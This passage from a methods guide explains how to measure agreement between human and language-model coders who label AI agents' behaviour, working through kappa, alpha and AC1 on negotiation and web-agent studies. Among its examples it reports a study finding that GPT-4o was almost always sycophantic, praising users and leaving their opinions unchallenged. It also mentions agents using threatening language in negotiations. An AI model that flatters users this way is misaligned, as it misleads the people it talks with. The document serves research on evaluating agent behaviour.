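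This objection is most convincing while researchers are still looking for categories, when a pattern that only one person notices may be the most useful one. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*, offer an alternative that assumes no correct answer. They merge several coders' lists of codes, then measure how much of the merged list each coder covered and how much each one added that nobody else had. They tried this on 127 online messages with four human coders and four prompted versions of a language model. When they gave one of the model coders an irrelevant conversation to code, its coverage was only 35.6%, so the measure can expose codes that don't belong. But a model told to produce far too many codes scored higher on both coverage and novelty than the ordinary version. The measures are therefore better for describing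 how coders differ than for judging whose codes are good.

The objection is much weaker when researchers report counts. The negotiation study's judge marked withdrawal in 940 of 2,880 rounds, and readers will take that as a measurement of what the agents did. If another careful coder with the same rules would find 500, the figure depends as much on the coder as on the agents. A count needs rules that someone else can apply, and researchers can test their rules by having people code independently. Halpin goes further in a 2024 guide, arguing that agreement statistics are appropriate only when people outside the team should be able to use the codebook. Statistics that show only that a team agrees with itself may make the coding look more rigorous than it is.

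Which view applies also depends on the behaviour. Geisler and Swarts contrast an author's name in an interview, which almost anyone can recognise, with a deliberate lie, which perhaps only the speaker can identify. Partition-setting is closer to the first example because the proposals, replies and purchases are all on record, while the fear behind a withdrawal is closer to the second. If several pilots fail to produce agreement about fear, researchers could count only the cautious purchases and discuss possible motives in a few selected rounds, without reporting a percentage for them. That seems better than dropping the question of motive, since Geisler and Swarts point out that the behaviours that are hardest to code may also be the more important ones.

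## Calculating agreement between coders

### Percent agreement and chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of units to which two coders gave the same label. In the negotiation study, the human labels for withdrawal matched those of Claude Opus 4.6 in 34 of the 40 checked rounds, or 85%. Some of these matches would have occurred even if neither coder had read the transcripts. The human labels for withdrawal were "yes" in 42.5% of the rounds, and Opus's were "yes" in 47.5%. Two coders who answered "yes" at random at those rates would agree about half the time.

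Percentages can also rank labels in the wrong order of reliability. In the study of failed web tasks by Luan and colleagues, the average pair of annotators gave the same answer for 93.9% of runs when asked whether the agent had violated a constraint of the task, but for only 86.2% when asked whether it had left a runtime problem unresolved. Yet kappa, which corrects for chance, was slightly lower for constraints (0.696) than for runtime problems (0.718). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on constraints, where about nine in ten answers were the same, but only 51% on runtime problems.

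Jean Carletta complained in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) that researchers who study dialogue were supporting their judgements with several different statistics, none of them easy to interpret or compare. Carletta urged them to adopt kappa, which content analysts were already using.

### Cohen's kappa, worked out for withdrawal

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two coders who sort units into unordered categories. Statisticians have since extended it in many directions, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review. The basic formula is:

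κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how far the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance.

Yao and colleagues don't give the counts for withdrawal, but these can be worked out from the two rates and the kappa of 0.70, which they do give. Of the 40 rounds, 17 (42.5%) are marked as withdrawal in the human labels and 19 (47.5%) in Opus's. If x rounds are marked in both, then 17 − x are marked only in the human labels, 19 − x only in Opus's, and 4 + x in neither. The observed agreement is therefore (4 + 2x) / 40.

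For the expected agreement, we multiply the two "yes" rates, multiply the two "no" rates, and add the results:

Pₑ = (0.425 × 0.475) + (0.575 × 0.525) = 0.202 + 0.302 = 0.504

If x is 14, kappa is 0.60, and if x is 16, it is 0.80. Only x = 15 gives 0.70, so the table must be:

| | Opus: withdrawal | Opus: no withdrawal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: withdrawal** | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| **Human: no withdrawal** | 4 | 19 | 23 |
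| **Total** | 19 | 21 | 40 |

The observed agreement is (15 + 19) / 40 = 0.85, and kappa is:

κ = (0.85 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.346 / 0.496 = 0.70

Chance would produce about 20 matches in 40 rounds. The coders matched on about 14 of the other 20, or 70%.

Kappa is negative when coders agree less often than chance predicts. The two coders here could not have reached a perfect kappa of 1, because they marked different numbers of rounds. Even if Opus had found all of the human coder's 17 withdrawals, its two extra ones would have limited kappa to 0.90.

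The formula assumes that the same two coders label every unit independently and that each unit goes into exactly one category. It also treats all disagreements as equally serious. Kappa stays the same if the two coders are swapped, so it doesn't show which of them was right in the six disputed rounds.

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of saying "yes". *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) also describes a baseline in which the coders share one rate. The difference matters when one coder uses a label much more freely than the other. For example, if coder A marks 20 of 100 rounds and coder B marks the same 20 plus another 30, they agree on 70 rounds. With separate rates, the expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. With a shared rate of 35%, the average of the two, the expected agreement is 0.545 and the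 result falls to 0.34.

The shared rate seems better for testing a codebook, because different coders are supposed to find a behaviour equally often. With separate rates, B's looser standard lowers the expected agreement, which offsets part of the disagreement it causes. The choice makes little difference for withdrawal, because the two coders' rates are close and both versions give 0.70.

### Three or more coders

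Cohen's kappa covers only two coders. With more, a researcher can calculate it for every pair or use the coefficient that Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. Fleiss' kappa starts with the share of coder pairs that agree on each unit. Four coders form six pairs. If all four give the same label, all six pairs agree. If they split three to one, three pairs agree, and if they split two to two, only two do. In general, if n coders label a unit and nⱼ of them choose category j, the share is:

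P = (Σ nⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Averaging this over all units gives the observed agreement. For the expected agreement, the researcher pools all the coders' labels, finds each category's share of the total, squares the shares and adds them up. This gives a shared baseline, even with two coders. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

Every unit needs the same number of labels, but different coders can label different units. Twelve coders could divide up a large set of negotiation rounds, with three of them labelling each round. But the result doesn't show whether one of the twelve was much stricter than the rest.

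*The Collaboration Tax* is a good example because it reports both the overall figures and those for each pair. Four experts labelled 100 runs in which two copies of a model had each seen half of a puzzle. Half of the runs had succeeded and half had failed. The experts did not know which model had played, how it had scored or what an automated judge had decided. They marked four behaviours as present or absent:

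| Behaviour | Fleiss' kappa, four experts | Cohen's kappa, lowest and highest pair | Cohen's kappa, judge against expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim is traceable to information an agent stated | 0.398 | 0.306 to 0.494 | 0.707 |
| An agent asks its partner for a specific fact | 0.650 | 0.467 to 0.772 | 0.668 |
| The agents combine both halves before the decisive claim | 0.694 | 0.608 to 0.832 | 0.725 |
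| The receiving agent reworks the answer before either ends the run | 0.567 | 0.368 to 0.696 | 0.508 |

With two categories, the expected agreement is never below 50%. The average pair of experts must therefore have agreed on at least 70% of the runs for traceable claims and at least 85% for combining the two halves. *The Collaboration Tax* attributes the low agreement on traceable claims to the difficulty of finding every invented value in a long deduction. The rule makes this worse by requiring *every* claim to be traceable, so an expert who overlooks one invented wall in a maze gives the whole run the opposite label.

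When a study has only two coders, the measured agreement can depend heavily on who they are. For reworking the answer, one pair had a kappa of 0.70 and another had 0.37, although both used the same guideline and coded the same runs. The average of the four Fleiss' kappas, 0.577, is uninformative because it describes neither the clearest behaviour nor the most disputed one.

The judge's kappa for traceable claims is 0.707, much higher than the experts' 0.398. *The Collaboration Tax* plausibly explains that a majority vote evens out differences in how strict the individual experts were. The gap doesn't show that the judge codes better than an expert does, because the first figure compares the judge with the experts' combined verdict, while the second compares individual experts with one another. It would be fairer to compare each expert with the majority of the other three. That would also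 avoid tied votes, which can occur with four experts and for which the study gives no rule.

### Krippendorff's alpha and missing labels

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered categories, replacing each D with 1 minus the corresponding agreement gives the formula for kappa. Alpha differs from kappa in how it handles chance, missing data and ordered categories.

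In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so Dₒ is 0.4. Their 20 labels consist of 14 zeros and 6 ones. If someone drew two of these labels at random, without putting the first one back, they would differ with this probability:

Dₑ = (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 0.442

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095. The observers agreed on 60% of the items, which is barely better than chance.

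This is the same shared baseline as in Fleiss' kappa, except that labels are drawn without replacement, which matters mainly in small samples. The 40 withdrawal rounds have 80 labels, 36 "yes" and 44 "no", which gives a Dₑ of 0.501. With a Dₒ of 0.15, alpha is 0.70, the same as kappa after rounding.

Alpha is most useful when some labels are missing. In Krippendorff's main example, four observers label 12 units, and 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. The last unit is excluded because it has only one label, which can't be compared with another. The other 40 labels all count, although some units have four labels and others only two or three. The calculation gives each label the same weight by dividing the number of ordered pairs in a unit by one less than the number of labels in that unit. Alpha for this example is 0.743.

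In the negotiation study, a third coder might have had time for only 20 of the 40 rounds. A researcher using Fleiss' kappa would have to leave out either that coder or half the rounds. With Cohen's kappa, each comparison involving the third coder would cover just those 20 rounds. Alpha would use all 100 labels in one calculation.

Kilem Gwet's chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* describes missing ratings as an important problem that the literature often overlooks. Alpha can be calculated when ratings are missing, but it doesn't correct for why they are missing. If coders skip the rounds they find hardest, the remaining labels will make the codebook look more reliable than it is. Researchers also need to distinguish a missing label from a negative one. If a coder reads a round and finds no withdrawal, leaving the cell blank makes that "no" look like a missing label.

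Alpha can also take account of how far apart two labels are. This would matter if coders graded withdrawal as none, partial or complete, since "none" against "complete" is a bigger disagreement than "none" against "partial". In Krippendorff's example with four observers, alpha is 0.743 when the numbers are treated as unordered names, 0.815 as ranks, and 0.849 as points on a scale with equal steps. A study with graded labels, unlike one with yes-or-no labels, has to choose between these versions, so it should state which it used and preferably choose before seeing the results.

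Researchers who code agents' behaviour also use alpha when no labels are missing. For the OPPO AI Agent Team's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), three experts independently labelled failures in agents that write research reports. They coded 24 records in the first round and 54 in each of the next two, and held about five hours of discussion after each round. The team calculated alpha with a free web tool by Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024). Since all three experts labelled the same records, Fleiss' kappa would have given almost the same result.

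### Several labels at once

All three coefficients assume that a coder chooses one value per unit. A negotiation round can have several labels, so the researcher has to decide what counts as agreement.

In an invented round, the agents clear up a confusion about who needs stone, after which one takes all the stone and the other all the wood. One coder marks repair and partition-setting. The other marks only partition-setting, having read the first messages as ordinary planning. Their agreement depends on the measure:

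- **Per label:** they give the same answer for four of the five core labels, or 80%.
- **Exact set:** their sets of labels differ, so they score 0.
- **Overlap (Jaccard):** they share one label out of the two that either of them used, so they score 0.5.

The per-label figure is the highest because it counts labels that neither coder used as agreements. Adding three auxiliary tags that neither coder marks raises agreement to seven out of eight, or 87.5%, although the coders still disagree about repair. The usual solution is to calculate a separate kappa for each label across all rounds, as Yao and colleagues did. This is also most useful for a study that reports how common each behaviour is, because readers can compare each label's prevalence with its reliability.

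Exact-set agreement is much stricter. Luan and colleagues treated each combination of their four categories as a separate category, so two annotators who agreed on three categories and differed on the fourth counted as disagreeing as much as two who agreed on none. Fleiss' kappa for these combinations was 0.574. On average, a pair of annotators chose the same set in 64.7% of runs, and all three annotators did so in 52.2%.

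If the annotators' disagreements about the four categories had been independent, the average pair would have chosen the same set of categories in about 57% of runs. The actual figure is higher, so disagreements about different categories tended to occur in the same runs. Some runs were probably hard to code in several respects, and these are worth rereading first.

Luan and colleagues also asked the annotators to pick the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error. They could not calculate kappa for this because step 12 of one run has nothing in common with step 12 of another, so there is no general rate of choosing "step 12" from which to estimate chance agreement. Instead, they reported that all three annotators chose the same step in 73.9% of runs and at least two did in 95.9%. It would help to know how many steps the annotators had to choose from, since two people guessing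 will agree far more often among five steps than among fifty.

The Jaccard score gives credit for partial agreement. Pitre and colleagues used it for their failed debates and reported overlaps of 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones.

These scores are not corrected for chance, which matters because some of the broad categories apply to almost every failed debate. In Pitre and colleagues' comparison of failed and successful debates, 94% of the failed debates had recovery failures and 93% had consensus failures. Coordination failures appeared in 53%, tool and evidence failures in 38%, and reasoning failures in 35%. Two annotators who marked these five categories at random at those rates would have an average overlap of about 0.6. A score of 0.82 is clearly better, but it is only a little over halfway from chance to full agreement.

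Jaccard scores also need a rule for units that neither coder labelled, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Counting such a unit as full agreement is reasonable, but it can raise the average considerably in a sample with many empty rounds. Researchers who want a single chance-corrected figure can use a version of alpha for units with several values. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for this version.

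### How much agreement is enough

In the best-known scale for interpreting kappa, Landis and Koch call values below 0 "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They describe these bands as "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example.

In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for only 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients. The Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 patients as certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist classed 44. The counts give a kappa of about 0.21, which is "fair" on the scale, a generous word for diagnoses that differed for more than half the patients.

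Later writers have changed the scale's labels and boundaries. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers an adaptation by Altman, in which values up to 0.20 are "poor", 0.61 to 0.80 is "good", and higher values are "very good". *The Collaboration Tax* describes its 0.398 for traceable claims as "moderate" and gives 0.40 as the lower limit of that category. On the original scale, both 0.398 and 0.40 are "fair".

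Krippendorff's limits are stricter, and alpha must usually be at least 0.80. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's 2004 textbook, which describes 0.667 as "the lowest conceivable limit", and only where tentative conclusions are acceptable. These figures also began as a working rule, which Krippendorff and colleagues adopted for a 1969 study of violence on television. They reported variables above 0.80 and used those between the two limits only for cautious conclusions.

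The kappa of 0.70 for withdrawal is thus "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on Altman's, and enough only for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Of the eight labels in the negotiation study, only withdrawal and threatening language (0.79) exceed 0.667, and none reaches 0.80. The comparisons with Krippendorff's limits are approximate, because he set them for alpha and the study reports Cohen's kappa. Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is, so coders who take different amounts of care can get the same value.

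A statistically significant kappa shows only that the coders agreed more often than they would by chance, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fleiss's kappa*. In a large enough sample, even a kappa of 0.1 would be significant.

How much agreement is enough depends on how the researcher will use the labels, as the withdrawal table shows. The labels from Opus look adequate in this sample for estimating how common withdrawal is. Opus marked four rounds that have no human withdrawal label and missed two that have one, so the errors partly cancel and the totals are 19 for Opus and 17 for the human labels. The Opus labels are less satisfactory for collecting examples of withdrawal to study or to train another model on, because 4 of the 19 rounds that Opus selected, or about a fifth, are not withdrawal according to the human labels.

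A researcher comparing models also needs to measure agreement separately for each model's rounds. If a judge tends to code short messages as fearful, it will record more withdrawal in a terse model than in a talkative one. That difference would be false even if the overall kappa were 0.90.

Some coding errors also do more harm than others. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 language models with human coders on 150 synthetic interviews about unmet needs in refugee camps. Several models reached an alpha comparable to that of experienced human coders. But the models varied in how well they recognised concerns about physical safety and discrimination, and needs that people expressed indirectly. An overall alpha gives a missed request for clothing the same weight as a missed report of danger. Marston and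 colleagues therefore recommend concentrating human review on the categories where errors would do the most harm.

It is usually better to decide before coding begins which errors would undermine the conclusion, and to set a limit on those errors. A researcher collecting examples of withdrawal might require that human coders accept at least nine in ten of the rounds the judge selects. Human coders accepted 15 of the 19 rounds Opus selected, so Opus would fall short, even though its kappa counts as "substantial".

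## Agreement on rare behaviours and in small samples

### Partition-setting in 40 rounds

Withdrawal occurs in nearly half of the 40 rounds that people labelled to check the judge. Partition-setting is much rarer there. Yao and colleagues report it in 10% of these rounds according to the human labels and 7.5% according to Gemini, which means four rounds and three. They give a kappa of 0.53, and only one table fits all three figures:

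| | Gemini: partition | Gemini: no partition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: partition** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Human: no partition** | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| **Total** | 3 | 37 | 40 |

The labels match in 37 rounds, or 92.5%, compared with 85% for withdrawal. Yet kappa is lower than the 0.70 for withdrawal, because two coders who rarely say "yes" will agree on "no" most of the time by chance. The expected agreement is 0.10 × 0.075 + 0.90 × 0.925 = 0.84. The coders could therefore exceed chance agreement by at most 16 percentage points, and they exceeded it by 8.5.

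Other measures give very different results for the same table. In the formulas below, Pₒ is the observed agreement and π is the share of "yes" among both coders' pooled labels, which is 7/80 here.

| Measure | Calculation for partition-setting | Partition-setting | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 37 / 40 | 92.5% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.925 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
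| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 0.075 / 0.162 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 2Pₒ − 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = 2π(1 − π) | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Positive agreement | 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 2 + 1) | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Negative agreement | 2 × 35 / (2 × 35 + 2 + 1) | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Positive agreement is the share of "yes" labels that the other coder matched. For partition-setting, the two coders gave seven "yes" labels in total, four of them in the two rounds they both marked "yes", so positive agreement is 4/7, or about 0.57. Negative agreement is the same share for "no" labels. Neither measure is corrected for chance, but coders answering at random at these rates would have a positive agreement of only about 0.09.

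The four chance-corrected coefficients are equal to two decimal places for withdrawal, but agreement on partition-setting looks mediocre or excellent depending on which coefficient is used.

### Three ideas of chance

The coefficients all use the same observed agreement of 92.5% but differ in how much agreement is expected by chance. For kappa and alpha, expected agreement is calculated as if labels were drawn at random at the coders' usual rates, which gives about 84%. For prevalence-adjusted kappa, it is calculated as if a coder answering at random would say "yes" half the time, so it is always 50% for a yes-or-no label.

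AC1 has the lowest baseline. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that coders agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they guess on only some units. Nobody can observe which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are spread. Coders who always guessed would use "yes" and "no" about equally, so if almost all the labels are "no", the coders probably guessed little. For partition-setting, the estimated share of rounds affected by guessing is 4 × 0.0875 × 0.9125, or about 32%. Half of those rounds would produce a match, which gives an expected agreement of 16%.

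Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, trace the dispute over the choice of baseline to two "paradoxes" that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. The first is that kappa can be low despite high observed agreement if one answer is much more common than the other. The second is that kappa can be higher when the two coders use a label at different rates than when they use it at the same rate. Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report positive and negative agreement separately. In 1993, Byrt and colleagues proposed the prevalence-adjusted kappa and recommended reporting kappa with two further indices, one for how unbalanced the answers are and one for how far the coders' rates differ. Shankar and Bangdiwala remark that researchers often don't report several indices together.

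### For and against the adjusted coefficients

Gwet gives an example in which two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say "yes" for 118 people, they disagree about seven, and they never both say "no". They agree on 94.4% of the people, but kappa is slightly below zero, which indicates less agreement than expected by chance. AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the kappa value plainly counterintuitive given how often the raters agree.

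Gwet also tested the coefficients by simulating raters who judged a trait that 95% of people have. For each person, a rater either knew the right answer or, 5% of the time, guessed at random, with yes and no equally likely. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability under this model, while AC1 was within 1% of it. This is a strong result if coders behave as the model assumes, but a coder who is unsure about a rare behaviour is unlikely to guess at random, particularly if the codebook requires strict coding, as the negotiation rubric does. Such a coder will usually answer "no", so two unsure coders will agree far more often than Gwet's baseline allows.

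Suppose a judge never marks partition-setting. The human coders marked it in four of the 40 rounds, so the judge would agree with them in the other 36. Its prevalence-adjusted kappa would be 0.80 and its AC1 0.89, although its labels contain no information about partition-setting. Kappa and positive agreement would both be 0. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to the observed agreement. That is a weakness here, because this judge would score 0.90.

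A similar problem arises with a judge that is equally good at recognising both answers. Suppose it is right about 95% of the rounds in which a behaviour occurs and 95% of those in which it doesn't. Its agreement with a perfect human coder is 95% however common the behaviour is, but the coefficients change:

| Rounds containing the behaviour | Kappa | AC1 | Share of the judge's "yes" labels that are right |
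|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 2.4% | 0.46 | 0.94 | 32% |

Kappa falls as the labels become less useful, whereas AC1 rises. A researcher who wants to use the labels needs to know that two-thirds of the "yes" labels in the last row are wrong. If kappa is supposed to describe the judge, defenders of AC1 can fairly object that it shouldn't fall, because the judge is just as skilled in the last row as in the first.

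Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that one coefficient can't simply replace the other. In particular, the usual verbal scales for kappa don't carry over to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which favours AC1, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. On Landis and Koch's scale, the kappa is "moderate" and the AC1 "substantial". But Landis and Koch devised their scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes applying it to AC1 as inappropriate. The same caution applies to *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints that calls both coefficients "excellent"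 from 0.80 upwards.

If partitions had been common, the judge would have reached the prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.85 for partition-setting only by still agreeing with people 92.5% of the time. In the 40 rounds, however, Gemini found only two of the four human-marked partitions and wrongly marked one of the 36 other rounds. With the same error rates and partitions in half of all rounds, it would agree with people about 74% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.47. Four partitions are too few for a reliable forecast, but the table gives no reason to expect 0.85.

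For rare behaviours, the most informative report is the full table with kappa and positive and negative agreement. Readers can calculate the adjusted coefficients from the table themselves. If a study gives only AC1 or prevalence-adjusted kappa, the coefficient may be high even though the judge seldom finds the behaviour.

### Repair has a different problem

The final labels for repair came from Opus, and their kappa of 0.30 is the lowest of the eight. Repair is also fairly uncommon in the human labels, at 15%, so it would be easy to blame the low kappa on rarity. The table suggests another explanation:

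| | Opus: repair | Opus: no repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: repair** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Human: no repair** | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| **Total** | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Opus found five of the six human-marked repairs, a better rate than Gemini's for partition-setting. But it also marked repairs in 11 rounds where the human annotation has none. If each error were equally likely to be an extra label or a missed one, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time. Opus seems to apply a looser standard than the human annotation.

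The adjusted coefficients for this label are also low. Prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.40, AC1 is 0.50 and positive agreement is 0.45. With Opus marking 16 rounds, kappa could have reached only 0.42 even if Opus had also found the sixth repair. The table is also a mild case of the second paradox. If the 12 disagreements had been split evenly, kappa would have been 0.25, so the difference in standards raises kappa slightly.

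Yao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how much a coder has to infer to identify a repair, since the coder must recognise both that someone offered a correction and that the partner took it up. This fits the direction of the errors if Opus often counts corrections that the partner did not take up. Rereading the 11 rounds could test this. If most of them contain a clarification that the partner ignored, the judge's instructions need a stricter test for uptake. If they contain real repairs that the human annotation missed, the human labels need correcting instead.

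More data would help with partition-setting, where the sample has too few cases to show how good the judge is. It would help much less with repair, because coding another 400 rounds under the same instructions would probably only confirm that Opus applies the label too often.

### A behaviour that is almost always present

The prevalence problem also arises when nearly every unit has the label. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied whether GPT-4o was sycophantic in spoken conversations about feminism with members of the British public. Sycophancy meant praising users and softening objections so much that users' opinions went practically unchallenged. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled all 452 conversations, and the researchers compared its labels with the primary researcher's on 19 test transcripts.

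For sycophancy, the two coders agreed on 18 of the 19 conversations (94.7%). The prevalence-adjusted kappa was 0.90 and the ordinary kappa 0.64. According to the published error counts, both coders marked 17 conversations as sycophantic, the researcher alone marked one, and both answered "no" for one, without which kappa would be zero.

The category "validation", meaning enthusiastic praise for the user's insight, shows how fragile ordinary kappa is in a small sample. Validation had the same percent agreement and prevalence-adjusted kappa as sycophancy, but its ordinary kappa was 0. The researcher found validation in all but one of the 19 conversations, while the judge found it in all of them. Because the judge gave every conversation the same label, its labels couldn't distinguish one from another.

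A second human coder then labelled the same 19 transcripts and considered all of them sycophantic. The judge agreed with this coder on 17, or 89.5%, and kappa was 0. The two human coders agreed on 18 of the 19, and their kappa would also be 0. The sample contains too few non-sycophantic conversations to test whether anyone can recognise one, so a kappa of 0 does not show that the two people coded at random.

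Frantzi and colleagues argue that kappa is uninformative in such cases and rely mainly on observed agreement and prevalence. They also published the error counts, which is good practice. The labels seem adequate for their finding that sycophancy was nearly universal, but provide weaker support for their finding that it was not associated with changes of opinion. To detect such an association, the researchers had to compare sycophantic conversations with the few non-sycophantic ones, and no coder found more than two of those in the test set. Random labelling errors in the small non-sycophantic group would tend to hide a real difference.

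### How far the figures could move

Kappa would have dropped from 0.53 to 0.29 if Gemini had missed one of the two partitions it found, and risen to 0.72 if it had found one of the two it missed. One changed judgement in 40 could therefore move agreement from "moderate" to "fair" or "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The same changes to Opus's labels for withdrawal would move kappa only from 0.70 to 0.64 or 0.75.

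Threatening language has the highest kappa in the negotiation study, 0.79, but this is based on even fewer cases. People marked two rounds, and Gemini marked those two and one more. If Gemini had missed one of the two, kappa would have been 0.47. Agent B made both threats, so they might even come from the same game.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. *Kappa Variations*, a set of statistical notes, gives a simple formula for kappa's standard error:

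SE = √( Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / (n(1 − Pₑ)²) )

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. For withdrawal, the standard error is 0.114, so the interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.92. For repair, it runs from about −0.03 to 0.63.

For partition-setting, the standard error is 0.26, and the interval would run from 0.02 to 1.04. The sample is therefore compatible with almost anything from chance-level to perfect agreement. Kappa can't exceed 1, so the upper limit also suggests that the approximation, which is meant for large samples, works badly here.

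The true uncertainty is probably greater still. In Gwet's simulations with 95% prevalence and 20 units, the variance of kappa between samples was about five times what a more elaborate formula estimated. The estimate was still about a third too low with 60 units and nearly right with 100. The same problem arises for a behaviour with 5% prevalence, because kappa doesn't depend on which answer is called "yes".

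### Rounds from the same game

The formulas also assume that the 40 rounds are independent, but the rounds came from only ten games. If the judge codes a pair's hints in round 1 as an agreement and the human coder doesn't, their codes may differ in the same way in all four rounds of that game.

The usual correction needs an estimate of ρ, the correlation between results within a game. If each game supplies four rounds, n rounds carry about as much information as n / (1 + 3ρ) independent ones. The 40 rounds are therefore equivalent to 40 independent rounds if ρ = 0, and to ten if ρ = 1, when all four rounds in a game have the same result.

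Yao and colleagues don't report this correlation. If it were 0.3, the sample would be equivalent to about 21 independent rounds, and the interval for withdrawal would widen to 0.39 to 1.00.

A researcher can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole games, as Tessera and colleagues did with episodes of their survival game. For the negotiation study, the procedure would be:

1. Put the ten games in a list, each with all four rounds and both coders' labels.
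2. Draw ten games from the list at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some games appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate kappa for the resulting 40 rounds.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Ten games are too few for resampling to work well, especially for rare labels, because it can't add cases that the sample lacks. If all four human-marked partitions came from one game, about 35% of the resamples (0.9¹⁰) would omit that game. Kappa in those resamples would be 0, or undefined if Gemini's labels contained no partitions either. Such results can show that the sample is too small.

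Spreading the same number of rounds over more games helps more. With ρ = 0.3, two rounds from each of 20 games would be worth about 31 independent rounds instead of 21, and one round from each of 40 games would be worth 40. But this adds reading time, because a coder has to read the previous rounds to tell whether the agents are continuing an earlier partition. Labelling one late round therefore takes almost as much reading as labelling the whole game.

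### Choosing which rounds to code twice

The ten games in the human check seem to have been unusually difficult. Gemini marked partition-setting in 25.8% of all 2,880 rounds but in only 7.5% of the 40 rounds in the check. Unresolved misaligned models were more common in the check than in the full data (37.5% against 21.4%), and Opus marked withdrawal more often (47.5% against 32.6%). Yao and colleagues describe the rounds as held out but don't explain how they chose the games. In a sample of the same size that matched the full data, Gemini would have marked about ten partitions for people to check instead of three.

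For rarer behaviours, even a representative sample is inefficient. The judge marked threatening language in 68 of the 2,880 rounds, so a random sample of 200 would contain about five of them. It is better to oversample the rounds the judge marked and then weight the results to represent the full data.

Suppose people label 50 of the 68 marked rounds and 150 of the 2,812 unmarked ones. They accept 40 of the 50 as threats and find one further threat among the 150. Calculated directly from these 200 rounds, kappa is 0.84. This is too high, because the sample contains far more threats than the games do. To correct it, the researcher counts each marked round as 68/50, or 1.36 rounds, and each unmarked one as 2,812/150, or about 18.7. The weighted table is:

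| | Judge: threat | Judge: no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: threat** | 54.4 | 18.7 |
| **Human: no threat** | 13.6 | 2,793.3 |

Kappa for this table is 0.77. This estimate depends heavily on the single missed threat, which now represents almost 19. With no missed threats among the 150, kappa would be 0.89, and with two it would be 0.67.

The researcher can reduce this problem by looking for likely threats among the unmarked rounds. For example, a program could pick out messages with phrases such as "if you don't" or "otherwise I will", and people could label many of those and fewer of the rest. Each of the three groups (marked, picked out and remaining) then gets its own weight. The sample should still include some rounds from the remaining group, because a threat in unexpected wording can only turn up there. The human coders shouldn't know which group a round belongs to, or they may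 look harder for threats in the marked ones.

The sample size should depend on how many positive cases the check needs, because a check with few positive cases can show little about a rare behaviour. The white blood cell study took its sample size from a published table, which gave 59 scans for a 90% chance of showing that kappa exceeds 0.50. With partition-setting in 10% of rounds, 59 negotiation rounds would contain about six partitions. If the judge missed one more of these, the share it finds would fall by about 17 percentage points.

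Suppose a researcher expects the judge to find about 80% of the true cases and wants to know this share to within 10 percentage points. The number of positive cases required is:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

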